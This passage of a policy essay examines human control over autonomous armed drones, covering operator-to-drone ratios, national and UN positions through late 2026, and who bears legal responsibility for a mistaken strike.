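Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision into the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate committee has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but committee approval does not make them law.

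### No maximum number of weapons per operator

Neither Additional Protocol I nor Directive 3000.09 limits how many weapons one person may supervise, and no state is known to have adopted such a limit.

US civil aviation rules, by contrast, allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. The applicant has to show that the flight will be safe. Companies use such waivers for light shows in which one pilot is in charge of hundreds of drones, so regulators can relax the limit when the task is simple enough.

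A photographer needs permission to fly two camera drones at once, but no comparable rule stops an army from giving one soldier fifty armed drones. The rules differ because civil regulators try to prevent accidents in shared airspace, whereas the law of war has to work for armies with very different equipment and in emergencies that leave no time to apply for permission.

A fixed military limit would also work poorly because, in research on fan-out, the number of machines a person could manage varied with the task and the interface. A limit of ten might be too low for reconnaissance and far too high for strikes in a town. Armed forces could instead adopt the civil burden of proof. Before fielding a system, a commander or developer would have to show from trials how many targets one operator can check and how many attacks the operator can stop in time. Any increase in the number of machines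 per operator would require new trials.

### Britain, China and Russia

British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, had earlier described a stricter expectation, that "the human at the end of the delivery chain" makes the last assessment of proportionality. A pilot with one drone can do that, but a supervisor whose fifty drones strike within a minute cannot do it for each of them. The number of drones per operator therefore affects whether an armed force can meet the older British standard.

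China proposed in a 2022 paper for the UN talks that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, work without human control throughout their mission, can't be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, adding a stop button would exempt a weapon, even if its operator had no time to press it.

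Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. On that view, Russian forces did not break any rule just by using a drone with no link to an operator in the strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. They still had to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions when they sent the drone to a gas station.

### What the experts removed from the draft in September 2026

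In 2023 the states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Proposals in the group have also included mechanisms that make a weapon deactivate or destroy itself. These mechanisms resemble the limits that planners can set before launch, and they don't help an operator who wants to stop a particular strike.

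The group's latest text, adopted on 4 September 2026, is weaker than the draft before it. American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours removing safeguards on the last day of the talks, according to Washington Post sources quoted by RTVI. The two delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, along with a clause on ethical considerations. They also removed the requirement that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike, and this removal caused the most concern, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

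The verification clause would have indirectly limited how many strikes each operator could carry out, because one person can check only so many targets a minute, however many drones there are. Without the clause, existing law still requires states to do everything feasible to verify targets, but they can argue about what is feasible.

The loss of the word "predictably" matters most for swarms, because their behaviour is especially hard to predict. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires American military AI to be reliable, so American diplomats seem to have objected to making reliability an international standard, not to reliability itself.

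### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the 1980 weapons convention, meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

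Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

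Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where decisions don't need consensus. Moving the negotiations would avoid the veto, but the states that refused to join would probably include some of the largest makers of these weapons. The mandate agreed in Geneva keeps those states in the talks but risks another weak text in 2028.

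The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others. Its 2021 recommendations include limits on the duration, area and scale of use, a ban on use where civilians are present, and effective human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation".

The ICRC's proposal protects the operator's ability to abort more than the others do. It would rule out a stop command that takes effect only after the strike, because intervention must be "timely", and a supervisor with too many machines to watch, because supervision must be "effective". It would also rule out most searches without a communications link, which is one reason armed forces that expect jamming resist it. The ICRC does not propose a number of weapons per operator either, so states that adopted such a treaty would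 still have to work out which ratios allow effective supervision.

### Who is responsible for a wrong strike

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They did not settle which people are responsible. For example, one of fifty drones might destroy an ambulance because its software mistook it for a military truck while the operator was checking another target. Responsibility might then lie with the operator, the commander who assigned all fifty drones to one operator, or the software's developers.

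The operator was closest to the strike but had no real chance to prevent it. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake is not usually a crime. The case for blaming the operator would be stronger if they had seen an alert about the ambulance and ignored it.

The commander chose the ratio of machines to operators, the area and the time, so had more influence over the outcome than the operator did. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. That doctrine is hard to apply to drones, because a drone can't commit a crime. It is easier to judge the commander's own decision to launch the attack with that ratio, in that area and at that time.

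The designers may know best when the software confuses ambulances with trucks. But they did not choose the target or the place, and they may have warned the army not to use the drones near civilians. If they hid the error rate, they bear much more of the blame.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it may have to pay compensation for violations. Victims don't need to prove which soldier or engineer was at fault, so state responsibility is the most dependable route to a remedy. However, it gives individuals less reason to be careful.

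The philosopher Seumas Miller treats responsibility in such cases as joint, meaning that each person who contributes to an outcome is responsible for it together with the others. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 supports this view, because different people were responsible for the missile criteria, the training and the missing equipment that contributed to it.

When many people share responsibility, each may feel little of it and no one may be punished. Armed forces could reduce this risk by recording, before an attack, who approved the target profile, who chose the number of drones and which decisions the operator was expected to have time to make. The operator would then be responsible for those expected decisions, rather than for every strike by the drones.

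DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that "the loop" is a poor standard for human control because its meaning depends on which process one has in mind. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Likewise, the supervisor of fifty drones could be in the loop for the mission but out of it for the decision about the ambulance.

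The term also sets no minimum standard for the human's involvement, so a supervisor who approves everything unread would still count as in the loop. DiNapoli further objects that the term draws attention away from people who made earlier decisions and encourages officials to add a human to a process without asking what that person can do.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the language of loops with "meaningful human control", secured by different means at different stages, and argues that it already applies such a standard in a disjointed way. Horowitz also wants to drop the language of loops but rejects "meaningful human control" because it suggests closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. They disagree less than it seems, since both accept that important human decisions can come before launch. A commander can't determine from either "appropriate judgment" or "meaningful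 control" how many drones to give one operator, unless someone also specifies what that operator must be able to check and stop.
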